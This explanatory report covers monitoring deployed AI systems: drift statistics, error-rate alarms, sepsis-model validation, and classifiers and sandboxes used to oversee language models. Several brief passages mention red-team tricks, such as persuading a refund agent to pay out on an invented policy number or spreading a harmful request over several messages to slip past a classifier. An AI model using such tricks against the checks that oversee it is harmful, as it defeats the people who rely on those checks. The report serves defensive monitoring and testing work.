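# Monitoring, feedback loops and worst-case testing of AI systems in use

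## What monitoring and worst-case testing are, and why release tests are not enough

Monitoring an AI system means measuring it in real use, continuously or at intervals, to see whether it behaves as intended. Worst-case testing means searching for the most damaging failures a system can produce, rather than measuring its average performance. Organisations need both because release tests cover only a small part of the conditions a system operates in afterwards.

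An online shop might use a language model as a customer-service agent to handle returns. The model reads a customer's message, looks up the order, checks the case against the returns policy and, if the policy allows it, issues a refund through a payment tool. An agent here means a model that takes actions through software tools. The company that developed the model is the provider, and the shop, which uses it in its own work, is the deployer.

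Before launch, the shop runs the agent through a few hundred practice conversations. *τ-bench* (2024), a widely used public test of service agents, works similarly. A second language model plays a customer with a goal, such as returning an item, and a program then checks whether the shop's database ends up in the expected state. Suppose the agent passes 90% of these conversations and the shop switches it on.

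### What the release tests cannot reveal

Real customers differ from simulated ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people playing customers with 31 simulated users on 165 airline and retail tasks, using the same agent throughout. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with the simulators. The simulators were politer, gave all their details at once and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake. People wrote short messages 29% of the time, compared with 1% for the simulator built on GPT-4o. Because the participants were playing a role and had none of their own money at stake, real customers may well differ even more from the simulators.

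An average over all customers can also hide a group that the agent serves badly. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested a retail agent with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people over 55 the gap was wider, 52.1% against 33.4%, though the second group had only 22 members. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the success rates are out of date. The result is still concerning because tests with simulated customers did not reveal the gap.

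The data also change. In January the refund agent receives messages from people returning gifts, who have no order number. This is data drift, a change in the inputs a system receives. Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. Suppose fraudsters discover that the words "arrived broken" get a quick refund. Messages with those words look the same as before, but fewer of them are honest, so the right response to them has changed.

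To notice this, the shop needs labels, which are the correct answers or real outcomes for its cases. The label for a refund may come weeks later, when the warehouse opens the parcel, or never, if the shop lets customers keep broken goods. Meanwhile the agent replies promptly, in good English, and no error appears in any log. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "silent failures" for faults that cause no software error but still hurt users or the business.

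The model itself may change without the shop's knowledge. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) define a silent update as a change that materially affects what users see and that the provider does not disclose. The provider may edit the standing instructions that accompany every request, adjust a safety filter or route some requests to another model, all without changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Abraham and Bucknall examined the public documents and interfaces of nine providers, and none gave outsiders a way to check that the model now answering requests is the one in the published safety evaluation. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" while the model behind it went through ten releases in nineteen months. It listed those releases publicly, but a shop that never read the list could not have told from the name that the model had changed.

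In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for unannounced changes at 189 endpoints (addresses at which providers serve a model). They sent each endpoint the single letter "x" every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities that the model gave to its possible first words. Each endpoint's own recent record served as its baseline, the recorded behaviour or data against which one compares later behaviour. They flagged a change only when new readings departed very far from that baseline, and found 37 suspected changes at seven of ten providers, with none detected at OpenAI. The changes remain suspected because only the providers know what happened, and the method cannot tell a new model from new hardware. One provider, Nebius, replied that it makes changes regularly.

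Rerunning the release test after a change helps only if the test measures the behavior that got worse. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that, in an exploratory comparison of several model versions, tests for particular risks found drops in performance that overall scores missed. For example, the refund agent could stop asking customers to prove who they are while its overall pass rate stayed at 90%.

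The agent may answer the same request from the same customer differently, even when the model is the same. This is partly by design, because language models normally choose each word with some randomness. Setting that randomness, the "temperature", to zero does not remove the variation. Chauvin and colleagues explain that servers process many users' requests together and on different machines, which slightly alters the calculations. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a study of software that checks contracts against company policies, found that repeated requests at temperature zero still produced different decisions, mostly where the policy was ambiguous, as returns policies often are.

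*τ-bench* introduced a measure of this variation, pass^k: the chance that k attempts at a task all succeed. If a task runs n times and succeeds c times, the estimate is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The score is the average over tasks. An agent that handles a refund correctly in four runs out of five has a success rate of 0.8, but for k = 3 its pass^k is 4/10, or 0.4. The older measure pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, would give the same agent a perfect 1. A single customer gets one attempt, so 0.8 describes her prospects. The lower figure matters to the shop, which has to treat like cases alike.

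In the broadest test of this kind, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task. The tasks included airline service requests where the agent could issue refunds. All the models often succeeded on one run of a task and failed on another. Many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions, but most coped well with deliberate faults such as a failing tool. In the service tasks, the most common rule violations for every model were wrong charges and refunds, according to the language model that graded them.

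Newer models are still more consistent on some kinds of task than on others. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each analytical task, where the correct decision was to go ahead, divert or stop. GPT-6 Astra was consistent on the "stop" tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 was more consistent on "stop" than on "go", and GLM-5.3-Flash showed the reverse. On "divert" tasks, 11 of 13 agents did not get all three attempts right on any task. A consistency score from one kind of case therefore does not apply to another, so a shop would have to measure simple returns and disputed ones separately.

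### Six things to monitor

The most systematic attempt to order the field comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in a report of March 2026 numbered AI 800-4. There Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, count any kind of measurement after a system goes into use as monitoring, and divide it into six categories. For the refund agent, each comes down to a question of this sort:

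| Category | A question about the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still refund the right amount to the right customers? |
| Operational | Does the payment tool respond, and how long do customers wait? |
| Human factors | Do customers understand why the agent refused them? |
| Security | Can someone talk it into refunding another person's order? |
| Compliance | Do its refusals respect consumer law and the shop's own policy? |
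| Large-scale impacts | If most shops use such agents, do some groups lose money they are owed? |

Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. An agent that misunderstands a dialect has both a functionality problem and a human-factors problem. No single shop can answer the last question, because it sees only its own customers. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, in *Position*, want governments to connect data on how people use AI systems with data on incidents and effects.

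NIST's staff drafted the categories from an initial 23 papers and revised them after three workshops in April and May 2025. About 200 outside experts took part, along with staff from more than ten federal agencies, and the reading list grew to 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' remarks and excerpts from the papers by theme. The result is a record of what practitioners find difficult, with no measurements of how well any monitoring method works.

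Its main conclusion is that best practices, validated methods and common terms are still at an early stage. Participants did not agree on who should monitor, how often, or how monitoring differs from an audit. One asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Others wanted to know how to set a baseline and how large a departure from it should trigger action. NIST's announcement of the findings, *New Report*, describes monitoring in the AI sector as "vast and fragmented".

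In November 2026, Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, of which 78 presented a monitoring approach or tool. Of those 78, 45 offered no formal evaluation, 24 reported only offline or controlled evaluations, and nine had evaluated the monitoring in live use. A buyer of a monitoring product today will usually have little besides the vendor's word that it catches the failures that matter.

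### Two kinds of feedback loop

The literature uses "feedback loop" for two quite different things, one desirable and one harmful.

A correction loop runs from a monitoring finding to a change in the system, and then to a check that the change worked. For example, a shop notices that its AI agent refunds delivery charges twice, corrects the agent's instructions and confirms on new cases that the double refunds have stopped. Rao and colleagues mean this kind of loop when they write that findings from use should improve both a system's design and the tests before its next release. Organisations can detect a fault and still fail at any later stage of the loop.

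In a self-reinforcing loop, a system's outputs shape the data that people later use to judge or train it. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses refunds for late deliveries. Some customers give up, so the shop's records show few successful claims for late deliveries. If the shop then trains the next version on those records, it will learn that such claims are usually invalid and refuse more of them. Naveed and colleagues list unwanted feedback loops among the reasons production systems are hard to maintain.

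A shop that corrects its agent using only the records the agent produced may believe it has a correction loop when it is feeding a self-reinforcing one. To prevent this, the shop needs some information from outside the loop, such as a human review of a random sample of refusals.

### Where the practices come from

Monitoring is older than modern AI and has two main origins, one of which is software operations. By 2008, according to Rao and colleagues, software developers were converging on DevOps, a way of working that joins development to operations and automates quality checks throughout. DevOps teams monitor speed, availability and error rates, but all three can look perfect while an AI agent refunds the wrong people.

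The other origin is banking, where a faulty credit model can lose money for years before anyone notices. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve issued its *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), another US bank regulator, also published. According to the OCC (2011), sound validation includes evaluating a model's conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring, and outcomes analysis, which compares the model's outputs with what actually happened, so validation continues after the model goes into use.

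The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced that text on 17 April 2026. It excludes generative and agentic AI, as the consultancy Patomak notes in *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. It therefore covers a bank's conventional credit model but not an AI agent that handles the bank's refunds, though other laws may apply to the agent.

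Machine-learning operations (MLOps) followed DevOps and brought automated monitoring to models that learn from data. Rao and colleagues think these tools provide only a small part of what more advanced AI systems need.

### How the two practices divide the work

Monitoring measures what happens in use, while worst-case testing is a search for failures that could happen. The difference matters most for rare failures. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 leads the agent to refund a customer's entire order history. A release test of 1,000 ordinary conversations has about a 90% chance of missing the fault (0.9999 to the power of 1,000 is roughly 0.905), but a shop with 50,000 conversations a month should expect it five times in that month. The risk from failures so rare that an ordinary test sample will probably miss them is called tail risk.

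Averages make tail risk easy to overlook. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score for this reason, since an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still score well on average. They also chose not to test deliberate attacks. For those an organisation needs red teaming, the form of worst-case testing in which people or programs act as adversaries or difficult users. (Organisations do not all mean the same thing by "worst case", which affects how they search for it.)

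A red team might find the order-history fault in an afternoon, before it does any damage. But it could not measure the fault's prevalence, the share of real uses in which it occurs, because red teamers deliberately choose unusual conversations. Its findings also apply only to the version it tested, and may not hold after an unannounced update. The team will also miss any failure that none of its members thought to look for.

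Monitoring has the opposite weaknesses. It can measure how common bad refunds are, provided the shop can recognise them, but only after the money has gone. It can't detect an attack that no customer has tried yet. Payment records also won't show customers who were owed a refund but gave up asking.

Monitoring and worst-case testing can guide each other. When monitoring finds a strange refund, testers can vary the conversation that led to it to see how much worse the result could get. The shop can keep the worst version as a regression test, a stored test that it reruns after every change. If a red team finds that quoting an invented policy number makes the agent pay out, the shop should fix the fault and then search its past conversations for customers who had already used the trick.

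## Detecting drift and falling accuracy in predictive models

A predictive model produces a number or a category, such as the chance that a borrower will default or that a patient will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. These models are easier to monitor than a refund agent that converses in free text, because people can later compare the output with what happened. The main difficulty is the delay before the outcome is known. A bank waits about a year to learn whether a loan applicant's score was right, and it keeps lending in the meantime. Much of the work on monitoring therefore tries to detect falling accuracy earlier, from the model's inputs.

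### The procedure, step by step

A bank may use a credit model to estimate each applicant's probability of default within 12 months. Default usually means missing three payments in that time, according to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023).

The bank first chooses a reference period to use as the baseline. It could use the data on which it developed the model, but those may be several years old. The first months of live operation are more recent, but any fault present at launch would become part of the baseline. Either way, the period should cover normal seasonal changes, so that the bank doesn't mistake those that recur every December, for example, for drift.

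Next, the bank logs each case: the inputs exactly as the model received them, the output, the model version, the date, and an identifier that lets staff attach the outcome later. Many faults arise before the data reach the model. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists some from hospitals: a new record system loses test results, a laboratory changes its units, or a new assay for troponin (a protein that signals heart damage) gives readings that doctors can't compare with the old ones. Simple checks for missing or impossible values can catch faults like these without any statistics. These checks matter because errors in data preparation can go unnoticed even when the model itself is sound, as Naveed and colleagues point out.

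The bank then compares the current distributions of each input and of the scores with the reference. Credit models usually sort a continuous input such as income into bands. Du Pisanie and colleagues advise comparing both the bands and the raw values, since incomes can rise gradually within a band for a while before many applicants cross into the next one.

After that, the bank has to wait 12 months for labels, and it never gets one for an applicant it turned down.

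When the labels arrive, the bank can measure two parts of accuracy. The first is calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates. If 100 customers have an average predicted default rate of 5%, the bank expects five defaults. Even with a perfectly calibrated model, about 6% of such groups would have nine or more defaults by chance, so the bank needs far more than 100 customers before it can attribute a gap to the model. The second is discrimination, the ability to rank risky cases above safe ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-defaulter, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The share of correct answers is a poor measure for rare outcomes, because at a 5% default rate a model that predicted "no default"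 for everyone would be right 95% of the time.

Finally, the bank repeats the measurement for separate groups of customers. If accuracy falls from 90% to 70% for a tenth of customers and stays the same for the rest, overall accuracy drops by only two percentage points. Dolin and colleagues frame this as a search, among all groups of at least a minimum size, for the one whose performance has fallen most since the baseline. The minimum is needed because very small groups show large falls by chance. Even so, a search through thousands of groups will find some whose performance fell by chance, and Dolin and colleagues list reliably identifying affected groups as an open problem.

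### The population stability index

Banks usually compare distributions with the population stability index (PSI). An analyst sorts the data into bins and writes q for a bin's share of the reference data and p for its share of the current data. The index is the sum over bins

PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p / q).

Both factors in a term always have the same sign, so no term is negative and changes in different bins can't cancel out. Suppose the bank divided its reference applicants by score into four equal bands, and this quarter's applicants fall into them differently:

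| Score band | Reference (q) | Current (p) | p − q | ln(p/q) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 40% | 0.15 | 0.470 | 0.071 |
| 2 | 25% | 30% | 0.05 | 0.182 | 0.009 |
| 3 | 25% | 20% | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.011 |
| 4 | 25% | 10% | −0.15 | −0.916 | 0.137 |

The total is about 0.23. Bands 1 and 4 both moved by 15 points, but band 4 contributes nearly twice as much because the logarithm depends on ratios, and a fall from 25 to 10 is a change by a factor of 2.5, while a rise from 25 to 40 is a change by a factor of only 1.6.

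By custom, a bank takes no action if the index is below 0.1, investigates if it is between 0.1 and 0.25, and treats a value above 0.25 as a change large enough that it may have to rebuild the model. The value in the example would lead to an investigation. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces these cut-offs to a 1994 book by Lewis, who gave them in an example without deriving them statistically. The cut-offs stay the same whatever the number of cases or bins, though both affect the index. If the population has not changed, the index multiplied by the number of cases n roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, where B is the number of bins, so the index averages about (B − 1)/n. With ten bins and 50 borrowers, that average is 0.18 from chance alone.

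Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million datasets for each setting. With ten bins and no change, the index reached 0.25 in 23.6% of cases with 50 borrowers and 0.9% with 100. Some bank portfolios have fewer than 100 borrowers, so these false alarms are a practical problem.

Potgieter and colleagues also simulated a real shift with a true index of 0.1. The 0.25 trigger fired in 54.6% of cases with 50 borrowers but in only 0.03% with 500, so more data made an alarm less likely. They describe this as a failure to detect change in large samples. That seems a little harsh on the old rule, whose false alarms in small samples are harder to defend. A true value of 0.1 is at the bottom of the "investigate" range, and nobody following Lewis would rebuild a model for it.

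The four-band example shows why the number of cases matters. If the current quarter had only 20 applicants, the bands would hold eight, six, four and two people, and chance would produce an index of 0.23 or more about one time in five. With 2,000 applicants, chance is not a plausible explanation for an index that high.

The index also doesn't show the direction of a shift. Current shares of 10/20/30/40 would give the same 0.23, though one pattern could mean safer applicants and the other riskier ones. The index also becomes infinite if a bin is empty in one of the two periods. Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest a simpler measure, the overlap between the distributions, which adds up the smaller of the two shares in each bin. Here that is 25 + 25 + 20 + 10, or 80%, which a manager with no training in statistics can understand. Potgieter and colleagues propose that the bank state in advance how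 much change it will tolerate, for example five points in any band, and then test whether the true change exceeds that limit.

### Significance tests and false alarms

A significance test replaces fixed cut-offs with a probability, called the p-value. This is how often chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one in the data if both samples came from the same population. By convention, a p-value below 5% counts as significant. Analysts choose among many tests. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. According to Dolin and colleagues, the Anderson–Darling test is better at detecting changes in rare, extreme values, and maximum mean discrepancy suits data with many inputs.

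With enough data, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, 50% of 100,000 customers were men when a bank built its model, and 50.5% of another 100,000 were men at review. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gave a p-value of 0.15%, clearly rejecting stability, though no credit officer would care about a change that small. A large lender may rescore millions of customers a month, so its tests would flag even smaller shifts.

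Running many tests also produces false alarms. If the bank tests 100 inputs every day at the 5% level, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, which means an average of 100 × 0.05 = 5 false alarms a day. If the inputs are independent, the chance of a day without any is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. Staff who receive five false alarms every morning will soon stop reading them. The bank can instead divide the 5% by 100 and require a p-value below 0.05% for each input. This reduces the rate to about one false alarm every 20 days but also hides smaller real changes. Dolin and colleagues favour less drastic procedures that limit the share of false alarms among all alarms.

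Checking a growing dataset repeatedly also raises the chance of a false alarm. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated a stream of data whose true average never changed and applied an ordinary statistical bound with a 10% error rate. The bound kept to that rate when they checked it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. When they recalculated it as each new data point arrived, the share of runs with at least one false alarm soon passed 10%. One remedy is to divide the 10% among all future checks, for instance half for the first, a quarter for the second and so on. But the tenth check then gets only about 0.01%, so the test can hardly detect anything by that point.

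### Drift without harm, and harm without drift

Even a perfect test for drift would not show whether the bank's model still works. Suppose 80% of applicants are salaried and 20% are self-employed, and the model correctly predicts that 2% of the salaried applicants and 10% of the self-employed ones will default. Its predicted default rate for all applicants is then 3.6%.

In one scenario, the bank advertises to the self-employed and the mix becomes 60/40. The index for this input is about 0.20, high enough to prompt an investigation. But each group still defaults at the same rate as before. The model now predicts an overall default rate of 5.2%, which matches the actual rate, so its predictions are as good as they were before the data drifted.

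The mix could instead stay at 80/20, leaving the index at zero, while a change in tax law doubles the default rate of the self-employed to 20%. The model would still predict an overall default rate of 3.6%, but the actual rate would be 5.6%, so the bank would have over 50% more defaults than it planned for. The bank can detect this kind of change, called concept drift, only from labels, because the inputs haven't changed.

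People are also poor judges of which drift is harmful. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small neural network on clean images of handwritten digits, then tested it on distorted ones. Moving the digit within the frame, which a person would barely notice, worsened predictions the most. In a second experiment, on photographs, only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog consistently worsened predictions by more than the allowed tolerance.

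A model's inputs can drift even when the customers stay the same. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a new lender that enters a market and runs a credit check on everyone for its own advertising. Every person's file then shows one more enquiry, and a model that treats enquiries as a warning sign will overstate their risk. A drift alarm would be useful here, but someone would still have to find the cause, because the statistics alone can't show whether the customers or the measurement changed.

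### Watching the error rate as labels arrive

Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that an alarm should fire only when a shift does harm, and that it should stay reliable however often someone looks. Their method has three steps:

1. On labelled cases that the model did not see in training, calculate its error rate and an upper bound on the true rate.
2. In use, recalculate a lower bound on the current error rate with every new label.
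3. Raise the alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound from step 1 plus a tolerance chosen in advance.

The lower bound comes from a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once with a stated probability. The chance of ever raising a false alarm therefore stays below a limit such as 5%, even if the bank checks every hour for years.

Suppose a model makes errors on 10% of 1,000 held-out cases. In the simulations by Podkopaev and Ramdas, a sample of that size added a margin of about 2.5 points. With a tolerance of five more points, the alarm fires once the lower bound on the error rate in use passes 17.5%. A true error rate of 16% would exceed the tolerance but probably never trigger the alarm. More held-out cases would reduce the margin, so the alarm could detect smaller increases.

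A long record of good performance also delays detection, though less obviously. The version of the test that lets the error rate vary over time checks the average error since monitoring began. If the model handles 10,000 cases with a 10% error rate and the rate then doubles, the average takes another 30,000 cases to reach 17.5%. The solution is to start a new test at every time point and act on the first alarm from any of them. This weakens the guarantee, which then limits the average frequency of false alarms rather than the chance of ever having one. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) shows that, for tests of this kind, the expected delay is shorter when a shift raises the error more.

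The method makes few assumptions about how the data change, but it needs true labels for at least some cases. There must also be a limit on how large an error can be, which is true of right-or-wrong decisions but may not be true of financial losses. Cases must be independent, and loans are not independent when a recession hits thousands of borrowers at once. The method also has to wait for outcomes, so if labels take a year to arrive, an alarm this December is about loans from last December.

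*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) treats monitoring as a betting game. Once a new case's label is known, the software calculates how strange the result is, for example by the distance between prediction and outcome, and finds the share of earlier cases that were at least as strange. If nothing has changed, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the shares are not evenly spread. A simple bet on strange cases multiplies the gambler's money by 1.5 − p, where p is the share. A very strange case with p = 0.05 multiplies it by 1.45, and an ordinary one with p = 0.9 by 0.6.

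In a fair game like this, which mathematicians call a martingale, the gambler can't expect to get richer. The probability that the money ever grows to c times the starting amount is at most 1/c. Starting from 1 unit, an alarm set at 100 units so has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely. Thirteen very strange cases in a row would trigger it, since each multiplies the money by 1.45 and 1.45 to the power of 13 is about 125.

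Ordinary versions of this game raise an alarm for any change, harmless or not. The main game in WATCH gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new inputs, so a mild change in the inputs doesn't set off its alarm. A second game tracks only the inputs. If both games raise an alarm, the likely cause is a change in inputs too extreme for the weights to correct. If only the main game does, the likely cause is concept drift. In a sepsis model, a somewhat younger group of patients should not set off the main alarm. A much older group than the training data contained should set off both alarms, and a new microbe that is unusually severe in children should set off only the main one.

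Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on public datasets in which they created the shifts themselves. On US medical spending data with a harmless change in inputs, the ordinary game raised needless alarms and WATCH did not. WATCH needed an average of 116 cases to detect concept drift, against 537 for the sequential test by Podkopaev and Ramdas with the same 1% limit on false alarms. On bicycle-hire data, the averages were 190 and 603. The advantage mostly disappeared when both methods used the weaker guarantee about the average frequency of false alarms. On the bicycle data, they then needed 156 and 154 cases. The ordinary game detected concept drift as quickly as WATCH, so the weights prevent needless alarms but do not speed up detection.

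WATCH also needs labels, and it assumes that the weights are accurate. Its general theory also requires that a new case may depend on which cases came before it but not on their order. The first four versions of the paper omitted this condition. Prinster and colleagues found the omission when they used the language model Claude Opus 5 to review the theory, and the fifth version contains a counterexample and a correction that doesn't affect the experiments. WATCH is a conformal method, and Dolin and colleagues doubt that the assumptions behind such methods hold in hospitals, where patients at one site or in one season resemble each other. They also object that these methods can't distinguish changed inputs from concept drift, but WATCH largely answers this objection. The tests on public datasets don't resolve the doubt about dependence between patients.

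### Estimating accuracy before the labels arrive

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reports that many teams use drift as a stand-in for performance because labels are often missing. A more direct method, which also needs no labels, is to estimate accuracy from the model's own confidence. If a model is calibrated, then 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct, for example, so its average confidence over a batch of cases estimates its accuracy on that batch.

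Suppose a hospital model reads 1,000 chest X-rays a month for signs of pneumonia. It is 95% confident about 600 of them and 70% confident about the other 400, so the hospital should expect 570 + 280 = 850 correct answers, or 85%. A new clinic then joins and sends blurrier images. The model still reads 1,000 a month, but it is now 95% confident about only 300 and 70% confident about 700. The estimated accuracy falls to 77.5% before any radiologist has checked an image. This estimate is right if the model's confidence levels still match its accuracy on the new images.

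That condition is strict, because a model may be overconfident about old patients and underconfident about young ones, with the two errors balancing out in the reference data. If the share of old patients then rises, the accuracy estimate becomes too high.

The method cannot detect concept drift, because its estimate depends only on the images and the model. For example, a new infection might look like a harmless shadow on an X-ray. The images could still divide 600 to 400 with the same confidence scores, but only half of the answers given with 70% confidence would be correct. True accuracy would drop to 77% (570 + 200 correct out of 1,000), while the estimate would still be 85%. Better calibration on old data wouldn't help. Two hospitals with identical images would get identical estimates even if the right answers differed between them.

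Other label-free methods also depend on assumptions that can fail unnoticed. Black Box Shift Estimation, which Dolin and colleagues discuss, estimates how common an outcome has become. Suppose a model flags 80% of patients with flu and 10% of those without. If it flags 17% of all patients in October and 24% in January, the share with flu must have risen from 10% to 20%, because 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.17 and 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.24. This works only if the model's flagging rates for patients with and without flu stay the same. A new strain with different symptoms would change the first rate and make the estimate wrong without any visible sign.

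Hospitals can also use substitute labels that arrive sooner, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90. Dolin and colleagues warn that these labels are noisy and can become less reliable over time. When experts can supply the true answer quickly, it is safer to have them check a small random sample. If radiologists check 400 random X-rays, the hospital can estimate the model's accuracy to within about 3.5 percentage points, which is enough to notice a fall from 85% to 77%. The sample has to be random because staff who check only the images with the lowest confidence scores will find a higher error rate than in the whole batch.

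### What has happened to models in use

The best-known attempt to measure decay across many models is *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, from 2022. It combined four types of model with 32 datasets and tracked the prediction error as each model aged. Error grew in 91% of the 128 combinations. In some it grew gradually, but in others it rose sharply even though the data changed moderately and predictably. Drift in the data could not fully explain the losses, because some models coped well with drifting data. The 91% figure is a reason to monitor models, but it doesn't show how much worse they got or how fast a given model will fail. Because error can rise sharply, checking a model once a year may be too infrequent.

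The standard example in medicine is the Epic Sepsis Model. The health-records company Epic Systems released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021 Wong and colleagues published a test of the model conducted independently of Epic. According to the review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, they found an AUROC of 0.63, lower than earlier reports had led hospitals to expect. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Results from other independent tests differed widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a range from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83, which is good.

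These figures show that accuracy at one hospital is weak evidence about accuracy at another, so each hospital needs its own baseline. They don't show that the model decayed. Part of the trouble was that the model was designed to use antibiotic orders as an input, and doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, of which about 3% involved sepsis. The old version kept running silently in the background, so they could compare both on the same patients. The new one was better at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. But the sites still differed a great deal:

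| Health system | AUROC per visit | Alert score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged visits with sepsis | AUROC per score, next 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 0.82 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 0.86 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 0.86 |

If Michigan adopted Emory's alert score of 37, it would catch well under 60% of its cases. The last column shows that measured performance also depends on the method of counting. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and it looks better when analysts count each visit once than when they check whether each score predicted sepsis in the next four hours. On that stricter count, staff would have to respond to 24 to 69 alerts for each true case. If a hospital switched from the first method to the second midyear, measured performance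 would fall without any change to the model.

The results also leave out some of the patients who most need a fast response. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues excluded those who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. The main results give one figure per site for the whole study period, so they don't show whether accuracy was rising or falling. Detecting a change would take repeated measurement, but only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration came with a plan for monitoring in use, according to a 2024 review cited by Dolin and colleagues.

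Dolin and colleagues want hospitals to replace occasional manual checks with formal tests. A hospital would first test for changes in the data and, if it found one, test whether performance had fallen by more than a margin that doctors consider important. It could also test performance against a fixed minimum. A further test can detect changes in where errors occur, even if average accuracy stays the same, as it might if accuracy rose by five points for men and fell by five for women.

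The order of the first two steps is risky. The test for concept drift needs labels, and a hospital without enough of them may run only the test on inputs. If the inputs look stable, the hospital would never reach the performance test and would miss failures that leave the inputs unchanged. A hospital that follows the proposal should therefore measure performance on a schedule, whatever the drift tests show. Dolin and colleagues offer a framework and a list of open problems, but no results from a hospital that has used the framework. They limit it to predictive models because they consider monitoring an unsolved problem even for these, and they leave language models to future work.

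## Detecting harmful and degraded output from language models and agents

Most of what a language model writes is never followed by an outcome that staff could check it against. If the refund agent sends a customer a polite reply that misstates her legal rights, she may believe it, and no later record will show the error. A program also cannot compare the reply with a single correct answer, because many differently worded replies would have been acceptable. A person or another model therefore has to read the text and judge it.

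For generative systems, Naveed and colleagues add relevance, toxicity, policy compliance and faithfulness (whether an answer keeps to the documents it draws on) to the usual list of things to monitor. Many systems first search for documents and then write an answer from them. Each step needs its own measurement, because errors in either can produce the same wrong answer but need different repairs. When the refund agent quotes the wrong deadline, for example, the search may have returned last year's policy, or the model may have misread the current one.

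Organisations usually combine four instruments:

| Instrument | When it works | What it covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Before the user sees the reply | All traffic | Blocks some harmless requests |
| LLM judge | Minutes or days later | Usually a sample | Makes systematic errors |
| Human review | Days later | Hundreds or thousands of cases | Slow, costly and intrusive |
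| Trace checks | During or after an agent's run | Every tool call | Rules cover only the faults someone foresaw |

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) similarly divides monitoring of the company's internal AI use into asynchronous checks and blocking interventions such as classifiers and sandboxes (closed environments that limit what an agent can reach).

### Classifiers that block in real time

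A safety classifier is a model trained to score a conversation for one kind of harm, such as help with biological weapons. If the score passes a threshold, the system withholds the reply. The classifier has to be fast because users are waiting, so it is normally much smaller than the model it monitors. It works better on the whole conversation than on single messages, because someone can spread a harmful request over several messages that each look harmless.

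A simpler tool, hash matching, detects known abuse images by comparing a file's digital fingerprint with those on a list. According to its Transparency Hub, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material, in the first half of 2026. Hash matching produced 12,614 of them, and a classifier for new material, which hash matching cannot detect, produced another 2,018.

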